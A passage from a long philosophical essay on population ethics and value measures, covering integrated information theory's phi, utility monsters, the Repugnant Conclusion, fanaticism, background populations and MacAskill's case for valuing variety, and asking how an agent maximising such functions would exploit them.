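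Hurka compares kinds of knowledge but doesn't propose this formula, so the dominoes don't refute him. They show how much is left to decide when someone turns his comparisons into a number. Requiring both reach and depth would be an improvement. The agent might then fill its minds with derivations from arbitrary axioms. Such derivations hold everywhere and can run for thousands of steps that build on one another. This is much less silly than endless remarks about which number is bigger, and some mathematicians might find it acceptable.

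Achievement raises a further problem, because Hurka reports that challenging activities have special value. A task becomes more challenging if it gets bigger or if the agent gets weaker. If challenge is measured by the share of an agent's abilities that a task uses, the easiest way to produce a great achievement is to create a mind so weak that adding two and two uses all its abilities. If challenge is measured by the number of steps, an agent seeking achievement should build machines that take a thousand steps to switch on a lamp.

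The repair works better for virtue. Hurka describes virtue as a higher-level good, which includes caring about other goods for their own sakes. If caring about knowledge is good, then caring about that caring is presumably good too, and a mind could add layers forever. But suppose each layer is worth half as much as the one below it. The layers above a good worth 1 are then worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never adds up to more than 1, and an agent gains almost nothing after the first few layers. The halving is an assumption, although it seems natural to think that caring about a good matters less than the good itself.

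### Judging the whole instead of the parts

All these weights still apply to one belief or one goal at a time. In *Intrinsic Value*, a chapter of his *Ethics*, Moore gives a reason to doubt that scoring them separately can work. He compares a drunkard who is intensely pleased with breaking crockery to a man who fully appreciates *King Lear*. Even if their pleasure is equal, Moore thinks it nearly impossible to believe that their states of mind are equally valuable.

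Moore then tries to explain why people believe it. Let A be the pleasure in some good whole, and B everything else in it. Moore allows that it is plausible that nothing is good without some pleasure, in which case B alone has no value. People infer that A and B together can't be worth more than A. Moore rejects this inference because the value B adds to A, V(A + B) − V(A), need not equal the value of B alone, V(B), as with poetry and enjoyment in Mill's example.

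The principle of organic unities applies here too, so we can't infer the value of a trillion minimal instances from the value of one. The value of a friendship may lie in what it adds to a life that also contains memories, projects and other people. A friendship between two minds with nothing else in their lives may then be worth nothing, and so may any number of such friendships.

The principle doesn't determine which wholes are good, however, and ordinary lives provide little evidence. Hooker's five goods can occur in 31 combinations, including each good on its own, but nearly everyone has at least a little of all five. Our judgements are therefore mostly about one combination. Many functions fit that evidence, including one that multiplies the goods. Moore thinks that nobody can prove or disprove such judgements.

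An agent that accepted organic unities would also look for the good whole that takes the fewest resources to make. If it is good to enjoy a play one understands, the agent can make a mind that understands a single line of *King Lear* and enjoys it for one second. To prevent this, the whole has to be closer to a life, and perhaps more than one.

### How large the repeated unit becomes

Some goods are relational, which is one reason to go beyond a single life. The philosopher William MacAskill's *The Saturation View* defends a view on which variety adds value to a world. A reader commenting on it suggests that we may not need such a view to avoid tiling the universe with copies of the happiest person. If relationships are part of welfare, and people can't have such valuable relationships with their own clones, a world of identical people will have low welfare, so the agent must make communities.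 It could still repeat a large enough community, but the reader thinks that many copies of an improved Earth would not obviously be worse than a more diverse universe. The reader also points out that other people would affect only how much welfare a person has, so that welfare could still count for just as much whatever else exists.

The minimum size of the community depends on the goods. If everyone needs ten friends who differ from her and from one another, a closed group of eleven is enough, so friendship alone gives the agent no reason to build a planet. Hurka's weights might give it one, because political achievement requires a population to govern and some goals need successive generations of people to pursue them.

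The requirement that people differ could also be barely met, by eleven friends who differ only in their favourite colour. MacAskill makes a similar point about the theory that two identical experiences count as one. On that theory, changing the shade of an object in the background would produce a separate experience with its full value, so the best future would consist of almost identical lives. To exclude the eleven friends, we need to say which differences matter to a friendship, and by how much.

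Even so, enlarging the unit is the most promising of these repairs. A universe of fond pairs lacks almost everything that people care about, but a universe of improved Earths contains nearly all of it many times over, so the only thing left to object to is the repetition.

### Phi and the conscious grid

One could try to exclude the tiny knowers and friends by requiring them to be conscious, or by weighting each mind by how conscious it is. That requires a measure of consciousness, and the best-known formal candidate is phi (Φ), from neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT). Phi is supposed to measure how far a system's effects on itself go beyond the separate effects of its parts, and in IIT this is the amount of consciousness.

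The computer scientist Scott Aaronson attacked the proposal in 2014. Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, defines an early version of phi for a system of n variables that all update together:

1. Divide the variables into two groups, A and B.
2. Hold B at its present values, set A at random, and measure in bits how uncertain this makes B's next values.
3. Do the same with the groups exchanged, and add the two results.
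4. Find the division for which this sum is lowest relative to the size of the smaller group. The sum for that division is phi.

If every variable keeps its own value, then however the system is divided into two groups, neither group affects the other and phi is 0. If two bits swap values at each step, phi is 2. A system has a high phi when no such division leaves the groups nearly independent.

Aaronson's counterexample multiplies a list of n numbers by a fixed matrix, which is equivalent to evaluating a polynomial at a series of points, much as the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs do. The numbers are remainders after division by a prime p larger than n. In the basic version, every group of outputs depends on every group of inputs as much as possible. All divisions then tie in step 4, which leaves phi undefined, so Aaronson repeats some rows of the matrix to break the tie. Phi is then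 (n/2)log₂p, half the information the system holds. If n is 10¹⁴, that is more than 2 × 10¹⁵ bits, which he thinks exceeds any plausible limit for a human brain. He finds it disturbing that he had to make the system less integrated to give it a definite, large phi.

A physical device can't connect every part to every other part, but Aaronson argues that it doesn't need to. In an expander graph, each logic gate has only a few connections, perhaps three, yet every group of gates feeds into a larger group on the other side. He is confident that simple gates wired this way would also have an enormous phi, though he does not work out the details.

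Nobody has compared these figures with a real brain. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, point out that phi has no definite value for brains, because the formula requires that a system's next state depend only on its present one, and brain activity, as usually described, doesn't meet this condition. The objection still holds, because it requires only that phi can grow without limit in simple systems. If a brain has some finite phi, a large enough expander has a higher one.

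Tononi replied in a 14-page essay, which Aaronson quotes at length in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that the expander would be conscious and added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates, each of which indicates whether its inputs differ, would be conscious too. Aaronson estimates that a grid of n gates has a phi of about √n, so it would take some 10³⁰ gates to reach a phi of 10¹⁵. A single row of gates would have a tiny phi however long it was.

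### Correcting phi or trusting it

For the other goods in this section, hardly anyone would trust the measure over common sense, or think the panel of switches reveals a surprising truth about autonomy. But Tononi does trust phi, and argues that common sense was also wrong about the Sun going round the Earth. Aaronson replies that we need clear cases to fix what a word means, such as people being conscious and simple grids not being conscious. Similarly, if a new thermometer gave a lower reading for boiling water than for ice, we would conclude that it measured something other than temperature.

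Adam McKenty, commenting on Aaronson's post, objects that each of us observes consciousness in only one system. He imagines people who have felt heat only in an electric kettle. They would probably think a frying pan couldn't be hot, because it has no cord or switch. The analogy is a good reason to distrust our confidence that grids aren't conscious. But those people would also have little reason to trust a formula for heat worked out from kettles, so the analogy doesn't favour phi.

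Tononi also appeals to evidence from the brain. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, against 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, yet removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. He explains this by saying that the cerebellum's modules lack connections to one another, which should make it poor at integrating information. Aaronson complains that Tononi trusts the common view about the cerebellum and dismisses the common view about grids. The complaint is only partly fair, because patients can report whether losing the cerebellum changes their own experience, and a theory that predicts their reports deserves some credit. But those reports don't show whether the cerebellum had a separate experience, and a grid can't give any reports to test the theory against.

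So the evidence comes from inside the familiar range, and Barrett and colleagues argue that even there it doesn't specifically support phi. The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which a magnetic pulse triggers brain activity. This activity is more varied and spreads further in people who are awake than in people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. IIT predicts this, but so do weaker versions of it and, arguably, rival theories.

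Supporters of IIT say that phi follows from axioms about properties that every conceivable experience has, such as being unified and being definite. If so, applying phi to a grid is more like applying arithmetic to large numbers than like extending a line through some points. Tononi and Boly (2025) set out this approach in *Integrated Information Theory*, and hold that a theory that explains our own consciousness well can support conclusions about other systems. On their account, even an experience of pure darkness and silence has an immensely rich structure. But Aaronson found no derivation of phi in the papers he read, and asked why the formula kept changing if the axioms determined it. Barrett and colleagues are more sympathetic to IIT, but say that even a repaired formula would need a proof that no other formula fits the axioms. Without that proof, phi is one of many functions that might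 give the same values for people but different values for grids.

Researchers still disagree about whether IIT is science. IIT Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues (2025) argue in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* that nobody could test the theory's core claims even in principle. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues reply in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that the accusation exposes a crisis in the dominant view, which treats consciousness as a kind of computation.

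Barrett and colleagues prefer to correct the measure by replacing phi with several quantities, including its average over time, how much the contents of experience change, and how complex their structure is. A grid whose gates are all inactive would have a high average phi, but its experience would never change and would be of an empty expanse of space. They conclude that such a grid, however large, has only a minimal form of consciousness.

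The need for some correction has since become more pressing. In *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, Mayeux (2026) studies a ring in which each unit takes the XOR of its own value and the values of its next two neighbours. He proves that a ring of 40 such units, all at 1, has a phi above 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ under the current definition of phi, which adds up contributions from a great many overlapping parts. This ring would fit on a small circuit board, whereas Aaronson's system needed a hundred trillion variables. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports a phi of 11,452 for a highly interconnected toy network.

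The correction handles this ring, at least when every unit is at 1. The XOR of three 1s is 1, so the ring stays in that state and its experience never changes. But an agent that gets credit for change can start the ring in a different state, and one that gets credit for complexity can vary the wiring. It is unclear how well a changing ring would score, because Mayeux's bound on phi covers only the all-1 state. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that their quantities could capture a sense of self or the capacity to suffer, and those are the parts of consciousness that a value function most needs to include.

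Someone who trusts phi completely still has to decide how a value function should use it. The function could count every conscious being equally. But according to IIT, conscious systems never overlap, so a working brain has one main consciousness in place of the many tiny ones its parts would have separately, and this function would favour taking brains apart. The function could instead add up phi, which would favour filling the universe with rings and grids. *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* (Pautz 2015) spells out the implication that a grid with ten times the phi of your brain has ten times your "amount" of consciousness. If that consciousness is an unchanging experience of empty space, someone can accept the figure and still think the experience is worth very little.

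## Vast lives and vast populations

A ring of forty logic gates is so unlikely to have experiences that its enormous phi score is mostly a reason to doubt phi. Older puzzles start with a life that goes well for whoever lives it, which nobody doubts is good, and change only its intensity, its length or the number of such lives. If value increases linearly with welfare and adds up across years and lives, a large enough increase in any of the three can outweigh any given number of excellent human lives.

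### A being that gets more out of everything

Robert Nozick described the utility monster in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a being that gains far more welfare from whatever other people give up than they lose. If the better outcome is always the one with more total welfare, people should give the monster everything they have.

Among humans, the same rule leads to something closer to equality. A meal does more for a hungry person than for one who has just eaten, so food usually does the most good when many people share it. But this assumes people are about equally good at turning food into welfare. Suppose r units of resources give a person a welfare of √r and the monster k√r. Total welfare is highest when one more unit would do equal good whoever received it, which happens when the monster has k² times as much as each person. In a world of eight billion people, a monster with k = 100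 gets ten thousand times as much as each person, which barely reduces anyone else's share. With k = 90,000 it gets just over half of all resources, and with k = 1,000,000 it gets more than 99 per cent.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit objected that we cannot imagine such a being's life even dimly. Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), think people might build one. They call a being "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources" a super-beneficiary, and describe several ways digital minds could qualify, including speed. In the online encyclopedia entry *Super-beneficiaries* (2023), alenoach says that digital hardware runs millions of times faster than neurons, so a digital mind might have centuries of experience in about an hour.

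Shulman and Bostrom also argue that rejecting utilitarianism only partly protects humans. Even if nobody violates anyone's rights, super-beneficiaries could have stronger claims than humans to state aid and natural resources, which would reduce what humans could justify keeping.

An EA Forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that the essay defines a super-beneficiary as an individual who converts resources into welfare better than any human, but then counts the large number of digital minds in favour of super-beneficiaries. The distinction between individuals and numbers matters for anyone who hopes to limit a utility monster's claims by capping how much one life can count. If each life adds 100x/(100 + x), where x is its welfare and ordinary lives have x = 1, no single being can count for more than 101 ordinary people. But a million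 copies of a being at x = 10,000 still count for about a hundred million ordinary people.

### The composer and the oyster

Roger Crisp's *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997) presents a thought experiment about duration rather than intensity. A soul waiting to be born may choose between the lives of the composer Joseph Haydn and an oyster. Haydn enjoys success, good company and travel, and dies at 77. The oyster feels only a mild pleasure, like that of someone floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel in charge offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

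If Haydn has 100 units of welfare a year and the oyster has 0.001, Haydn's 77-year life contains 7,700 units. The oyster's total exceeds this after 7.7 million years. If its pleasure were a thousand times fainter, its total would still exceed Haydn's, but only after 7.7 billion years.

The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart had made much the same comparison in the second volume of *The Nature of Existence* (1927). He compared a million-year life rich in knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure with an "oyster-like" life that had very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. He concluded that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough. He expected some moralists to find this conclusion repugnant, but did not think that was a reason to reject it.

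A small change to the function blocks the result. If each year of a life counts for 0.01 per cent less than the year before, Haydn's life is worth about 7,671 instead of 7,700, a difference nobody could detect by judging lives. The oyster's life can never be worth more than 10, however long it lasts. But the discount also applies to Haydn. If he kept composing at 100 units a year, then after about 115,000 years another year would be worth less than the oyster's first. An endless life at his level is worth only 130 times his actual one, so he should refuse to exchange 77 certain years for a one-in-two-hundred chance of living that well forever. Some people would accept that, but few would have expected their preference for Haydn's life over an oyster's to commit them to it.

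### Ten billion people or a quadrillion

The Repugnant Conclusion involves a vast number of lives, whereas the oyster case involves one vastly long life. Parfit compared it to Nozick's monster, and thought it the better objection because we can imagine a life barely worth living. A happy population of ten billion people, each with a lifetime welfare of 100, has a total welfare of 10¹². A population of a quadrillion (10¹⁵), each at 0.01, has a total of 10¹³, so on the total view it is ten times better.

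Parfit also reached the conclusion without assuming the total view. If ten billion more people at 90 join the happy population and take nothing from anyone, that doesn't seem to make things worse. If everyone then moves to 96, the first group loses 4 each and the second gains 6, so total welfare, average welfare and equality all improve. Twenty billion people at 96 therefore seem better than ten billion at 100. After 113 such steps in the same proportions, there are about 10⁴⁴ people, each with a welfare just under 1.

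These two steps are the same in every round, apart from the scale. Anyone who stops at the eightieth round therefore has to explain why an exchange that was an improvement at the fifth no longer is. This applies even to someone who objects that the steps persuade us only because we picture a few billion people.

Related conclusions are even harder to accept. Under what MacAskill calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, a world with any number of terrible lives and enough barely good ones is better than a world with only wonderful lives. In the example, adding ten billion people at −100 to the vast population lowers its total to 9 × 10¹², which is still nine times the happy population's total. Baker (2024) discusses the Negative Repugnant Conclusion, under which, for any number of hellish lives, some number of barely bad lives would be worse. Pummer's hangnail example compares pains in the same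 way.

### Ceilings, averages and critical levels

Putting a ceiling on the value of total welfare doesn't change the ranking. Since 100x/(100 + x) always rises with x, the population with the greater total still ranks higher, as tiling did. Three other rules rank the happy population higher. The average view ranks worlds by average welfare. Variable value views multiply the average by a function of population size that levels off, so each added life counts for less. Hurka proposed such views in 1983, and Yew-Kwang Ng discussed one in 1989 under the name Theory X′. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding the results.

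The table applies these rules to the two populations and to a third, in which ten billion people live in torment. On the variable value view, a population of N people has an effective size of KN/(K + N), where K is a hundred billion. The critical level is 1.

| Rule | Ten billion at 100 | A quadrillion at 0.01 | Ten billion at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10¹² | 10¹³ | −10¹² |
| Average | 100 | 0.01 | −100 |
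| Variable value | 9.1 × 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | −9.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Critical level | 9.9 × 10¹¹ | −9.9 × 10¹⁴ | −1.01 × 10¹² |

On the critical-level view, the vast population is nearly a thousand times worse than the tormented one, even though everyone in the vast population has a life worth living. Philosophers call this the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, note that a rule that gives each life a number and adds the numbers must imply either this conclusion or the Repugnant Conclusion.

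The average view implies that adding people who suffer slightly less improves Beckstead's hell. It also implies that adding tortured people to a happy world can be better than adding people with good lives. Suppose ten billion people live at 100. Adding a million tortured people at −100 lowers the average to 99.98, while adding ten billion people at 50 lowers it to 75. On the variable value view in the table, adding the ten billion good lives is better. But if the world starts with ten trillion people at 100 and both additions are a thousand times larger, adding the tortured people is better on that view too. The variable value view behaves like the total view in small worlds and like the average view in large ones, so it has the average view's faults in the large worlds where its defenders need it.

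None of these three rules solves the problem of the utility monster. If the same people exist whatever one does, the average is the total divided by a constant, so giving everything to the monster raises both.

One could instead limit the total value that similar experiences can contribute, and set a lower overall limit for barely good experiences than for better ones, as MacAskill does in his Saturation View. Any such proposal also needs a rule for bad lives. Suppose the total value of good lives is capped but the total disvalue of bad lives is not. Let each galaxy contain 1,000 units of good and 1 of bad, and let the good across all galaxies count for at most a million. The first galaxies improve the world, but once there are more than a million of them, the world is worse than an empty one, even though every galaxy contains far more good than bad. If the disvalue of bad lives is capped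 too, adding more misery to a world that already has enough of it hardly makes that world worse.

### Goods that no amount of anything else can match

Crisp told his story to explain John Stuart Mill's view of higher pleasures. On one reading of Mill, the angel's offer isn't worth taking because no amount of the oyster's pleasure could match Haydn's. Philosophers call this lexical superiority, by analogy with dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use later letters only to break ties. On a lexical view, each world gets one number for higher goods and one for lower, and the second matters only when the first are equal. Weaker versions require some minimum amount of the higher good before it outranks everything lower.

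It is hard to say where a lexical view should draw the line between higher and lower lives. Suppose a series of lives leads in 1,146 steps from Haydn's 100 units a year down to the oyster's 0.001, each life 1 per cent less good per year than the last but a thousand times longer. If every step is an improvement, the oyster's life is better than Haydn's. On a lexical view, then, there must be a step at which a life becomes 1 per cent less good per year and no extra length can make up for it. Nobody can say which lost hair makes a person bald, either, and Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, argues that several of the best-known arguments against lexical views have little more force than that puzzle, because the boundary between higher and lower lives may be vague.

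Thomas nonetheless thinks that risk causes serious trouble for lexical views, and aims the argument at a version Parfit defended in 2016. On Parfit's version, each extra life worth living adds value that doesn't diminish, yet no number of barely good lives is better than many excellent ones. With the populations in the table, the argument runs:

1. Compare a certainty of ten vast populations with a gamble that gives one vast population, or, with a small probability, the happy population instead. If that probability is small enough, say one in a hundred, the certainty seems better.
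2. So the step from one vast population to the happy one is worth less than a hundred times the step from one vast population to ten.
3. If the value of extra lives doesn't diminish, a trillion times as many barely good lives must be worth far more than a hundred times that second step.
4. So enough vast populations are better than the happy one, which the lexical view denies.

Vagueness doesn't block this argument, because it doesn't require an exact ratio. Parfit's defender could drop the claim that the value of extra lives doesn't diminish. Otherwise, she has to reject the first step for every chance, not just one in a hundred. She must then hold that any chance of the happy population, even one in a trillion trillion, is worth more than any number of barely good lives for certain. Almost every choice slightly changes the probability that excellent lives will exist, so on this view barely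 good lives would hardly ever affect what anyone should do.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

On lexical views, a tiny chance can outweigh a certain good only if it is a chance of a higher good. Fanaticism allows this for a tiny chance of enough of anything good. Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* defines it as the view that any good outcome is worse than some tiny chance of a vastly greater good, and any bad outcome is less bad than some tiny chance of a vastly greater disaster. Anyone who accepts the total view and ranks gambles by their expected value is a fanatic. In MacAskill's example, a guarantee of a billion galaxies of bliss would be worse than a gamble with a 99.99999 per cent chance of a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering and a 0.00001 per cent chance of something good enough.

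Yet a series of reasonable choices also leads there. Suppose someone is certain to get one more year of happy life. She can exchange it for a 99 per cent chance of a thousand years, and most people would. She can then exchange that for a 98.01 per cent chance of a million years, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the number of years by 1,000. After 2,062 exchanges, she has less than one chance in a billion of living for 10⁶¹⁸⁶ years. If every exchange was an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, then this gamble is better than the certain year.

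In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive properties. Under a reckless theory, one should accept the final ticket. Under a non-transitive theory, each exchange is acceptable but the whole series is not. Under a timid theory, at least one exchange should be rejected, so it can be acceptable to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.

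Functions with a ceiling are timid. If V = 100x/(100 + x), where x is the total welfare of a world, then a guaranteed total of 10,000 has a value of 99.01. A gamble with a 99 per cent chance of a higher total, and otherwise nothing, can't be worth more than 99, because V never exceeds 100. The function therefore ranks the gamble below the guaranteed 10,000, however large the prize. That may seem sensible to someone who thinks a world of 10,000 is already superb, but less so to someone who takes x to measure how good a world is and so thinks the prize could be a trillion times better.

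Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* raises two further objections to rejecting fanaticism. Someone who rejects it can compare gambles differently at different scales. On the bounded function, a 50% chance of 3 is better than a certain 1, but a 50% chance of 3,000 is worse than a certain 1,000. Alternatively, they can hold that sufficiently small chances never beat a certainty, whatever the amounts. But then any series of probabilities from certainty down to the tiny chance must contain two neighbours where no prize at the lower probability, however large, beats any prize at the higher one, however small. Those two probabilities can be arbitrarily close.

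In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney, who co-wrote *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, looks for a middle position that he calls permissivism. It allows a person's preferences to be incomplete, so she need not rank a tiny chance of a vast good above or below a smaller good that is certain. Either choice is then permissible, but the theory gives no guidance in the cases where people most wanted it.

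Russell discusses another awkward feature of timid functions. They violate separability, the principle that which option is best shouldn't depend in strange ways on distant places and times. Under the same bounded function, if the rest of the universe is empty, a certain gain of 1 is better than a 1 per cent chance of a gain of 200, by 0.99 to 0.67. If a distant galaxy that neither option affects already contains 10,000 units of welfare, the gamble is about twice as good as the certain gain.

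### Everyone else who has ever lived

Tarsney and Thomas show how strong this dependence on other lives can be. They call a rule additive if it gives each life a number based only on that life's welfare and adds up the numbers. The total and critical-level views are additive, while average and variable value views aren't. Tarsney and Thomas then ask how the non-additive rules behave with a growing background population, meaning the lives that will exist whatever anyone chooses.

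For the average view, the answer takes one line of algebra. Suppose the background contains B lives with average welfare c, and someone adds n lives with average welfare w. The overall average changes by

n(w − c)/(n + B).

If B is much larger than any n being compared, the denominator is nearly the same for every option. The ranking then depends on n(w − c), as in the critical-level view with critical level c. If c is zero, this is the total view.

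The happy and vast populations show the change. Suppose the background has an average welfare of zero:

| Lives in the background | Average with ten billion at 100 added | Average with a quadrillion at 0.01 added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.01 |
| 10¹³ | 0.0999 | 0.0099 |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.0010 | 0.0050 |
| 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0000015 | 0.000015 |

The ranking reverses once the background exceeds about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ lives. In the last row, adding the vast population is ten times better, as it is on the total view. The background in that row is an estimate of how many mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, which Tarsney and Thomas call extremely conservative. The estimate is based on a hundred billion wild mammals being alive at any time, with a tenth of them dying each year. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰ lives.

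They prove the same result for variable value views, which also converge on a critical-level view. Rules that subtract a penalty for inequality converge on prioritarianism, an additive view on which a gain in welfare counts for more the worse off the recipient is. These results require finitely many lives and a background population that keeps the same average welfare as it grows or, for rules that penalize inequality, the same distribution of welfare. The penalty must also change smoothly with that distribution. How large the background needs to be depends on the options. Variable value views have no general threshold, because the value of extra lives might start to level off only at some enormous population.

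This last condition leaves the average view some protection. The theorem fixes the options and lets the background grow, but the Repugnant Conclusion fixes a level of welfare and lets the number of lives grow. If the background has an average of zero, adding lives at a positive level w keeps the overall average below w, however many are added. With 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals in the background, enough lives at 0.01 can outweigh ten billion excellent lives, but no number of lives at a ten-millionth of a unit can. An average utilitarian can therefore still say that some lives are too poor for any number of them to outweigh the excellent ones. But the cut-off is about 0.0000015, compared with 100 in an otherwise empty universe, and it depends on the number of mammals in the background.

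The average welfare of the background also matters. If it is 1, the average view agrees with the critical-level row of the earlier table once there are about a trillion background lives, so adding the tormented population is better than adding a quadrillion people with lives worth living. If it is −1, the average view implies that adding a quadrillion people at −0.5 is better than adding ten billion at 100. Tarsney and Thomas suspect that most of the background is small animals that die young, which would put the average near zero, perhaps slightly below. If the background is mainly advanced alien civilisations, they think the average could be almost anything.

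The same reasoning makes large numbers overwhelmingly important again, a result many people adopt the average view to avoid. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people alive now with a welfare of 1, and 10¹⁷ future people with a welfare of 2 who will exist only if humanity escapes a catastrophe that has a probability of one half. They rank gambles by expected average welfare and ask how much welfare each living person should give up to reduce that probability by one in a hundred million. With no background population, the answer is 0.00000002 units. With 10²⁰ background lives averaging zero, it is 0.2 units, which is a fifth of each living person's welfare and almost exactly what the total view recommends.

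### Leaving the background out

A defender of the average view may reply that a mouse shouldn't count as a whole life. Tarsney and Thomas consider weighting animals by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons, which cuts their estimate to about 10¹³. This puts the happy population back ahead in the example above, so the reply has some force. But the lower estimate still leaves a thousand background lives for each person alive today, and it includes only mammals. If intelligent life is common, at least 99 per cent of it is probably too far away for us ever to reach, and discounting mice wouldn't reduce that part of the background population.

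Another reply is to average only over lives that one's choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better. It can also bring people who accept the same theory into conflict. In their example, the first of two agents creates either one life at 0, which will be over before the second agent chooses, or one later life at −1. The second agent then creates either three lives at 5 or one at 6. If the first agent creates the life at 0, the second agent has no one else to consider and chooses the single life at 6. So the first agent creates the life at −1 instead, because it will still count for the second agent, who then prefers the three lives at 5. Both agents would have preferred the life at 0 followed by the three at 5.

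Tarsney and Thomas don't think this refutes non-additive views, but it does undermine a common reason for holding them. The average view seems to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion because people test it on two populations with nobody else in the universe. In a universe like ours, it may favour the vast population after all, and it also violates separability. Lexical and critical-level views avoid this problem because they ignore the background population, but they have other problems.

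An average utilitarian would also be open to manipulation. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way accepts the average view and everyone in Andromeda the total view, and that the two galaxies can exchange only messages. The Andromedans could breed an astronomical number of tiny, short-lived animals with bland experiences and send proof. The background population's average welfare would then be close to zero, and the people of the Milky Way would have to start acting like total utilitarians.

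## A universe of identical lives and the value of variety

On total, average, variable value and critical-level views, a world's value depends only on how many lives it contains and how well each one goes. Variety among the lives doesn't matter, so the argument for filling the universe with hedonium also supports filling it with copies of the most efficient kind of life. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. In April 2026 he published a draft of an axiology meant to avoid it, based on joint work with Christian Tarsney. The two plan to turn the draft into an academic paper.

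### Variety and Homogeneity

MacAskill compares two worlds of the same vast size. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and the lives differ enormously in physical form, personality, interests and accomplishments. The best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same history. He thinks Variety is better. He also thinks future people may face a choice like this if they can copy digital minds.

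Two widely accepted principles imply the opposite:

- **Pareto:** if two worlds contain the same people, and everyone is at least as well off in the first world and someone is better off, the first world is better.
- **Anonymity:** if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose Variety contains three people, at 98, 99 and 100. If we raise the first two to 100 without changing what kind of lives they have, the new world is better than Variety by Pareto. The new world and Homogeneity both have three people at 100, so they are equally good by Anonymity. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

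Someone who prefers Variety can block this proof by rejecting Anonymity, which treats three different people at 100 as interchangeable with three copies. But if the same three people exist in both worlds, and in the second they all live the life of the person at 100, then the second world is better by Pareto alone. MacAskill therefore replaces both principles with versions that apply only when the two worlds contain the same kinds of life.

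### Why variety might matter in itself

MacAskill accepts two reasons to prefer Variety that don't depend on variety being good in itself. Variety helps people explore and learn, and a varied future is a sensible hedge because nobody is sure what is good. He thinks Homogeneity is worse even apart from these reasons, and he gives four arguments.

MacAskill asks us to imagine a moment of love or insight so wonderful that people would give up years of ordinary happiness to have it. That moment never occurs, because another is very slightly better and takes the same resources, so the universe consists of endless repetitions of the better one. He feels this as a tremendous loss. He traces a similar idea, the principle of plenitude, back to Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz. It holds that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would create many forms of worthwhile life, not just the best. Such a God never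 has to choose between them, so the principle supports adding lesser lives to the best ones, which the total view also favours. In Variety, however, the lesser lives use resources that could have supported better ones.

MacAskill also appeals to choices within a life. Someone who could live for an extremely long time would probably choose many kinds of wonderful experience over endless repetition of the best one, even if she would never get bored. If variety is good within a life, it may be good across lives too. Paolo Lammens, replying to MacAskill on the EA Forum, doubts that anyone can imagine never getting bored, because nothing in human experience is like that. People who consider the example may then prefer variety because they are still imagining boredom.

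*Replication Ethics* (Kent 2019) describes a case that is easier to imagine. Someone promises you an extra year of life as a computer emulation, and then promises to run exactly the same year again in other, independent emulations. No copy can get bored, because each lives the year for the first time. Kent would be happy about the first promise, but his gratitude for the second would be "at best muted". His reaction is better evidence, though it may show only that he doesn't think of the copies' good fortune as his own.

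MacAskill's third argument is that some things have special value because they exist at all. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than its replicas, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. The South Pole example is weak because the first journey was also much harder. JKM, another of MacAskill's critics on the forum, imagines a polar bear that walks a route no bear has walked before. If the walk feels like any other, its novelty seems worthless.

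Finally, MacAskill argues that valuing variety helps with other problems in axiology, including the Repugnant Conclusion and fanaticism. As JKM points out, this is a reason to adopt the particular theory that solves those problems, but it is hardly evidence that variety is good in itself.

### Counting each experience once

The simplest way to stop copies from adding value is to deny that they add experiences. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or one. He calls these answers Duplication and Unification, and defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no more pain, so a hedonist would have no reason to avoid it. And if the universe is infinite, which he thought likely, chance processes have produced every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody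 could cause any pleasure or pain.

Unification would also undermine ordinary evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers measure the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 K, and others get a faulty reading of 3.1 K. Our reading of 2.7 K is informative because far more observers get the true value than a false one. Bostrom argues that if identical experiences counted only once, the two readings would be equally common.

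But Duplication makes copies very easy to produce. Bostrom imagines a conscious mind running on a computer made of copper wires. If someone inserts a sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, the two halves can no longer affect each other, and Bostrom concludes that there are now two streams of identical experience. An agent that counts both streams could double the pleasure in a computer by slicing it in half, and keep slicing as long as the pieces still worked.

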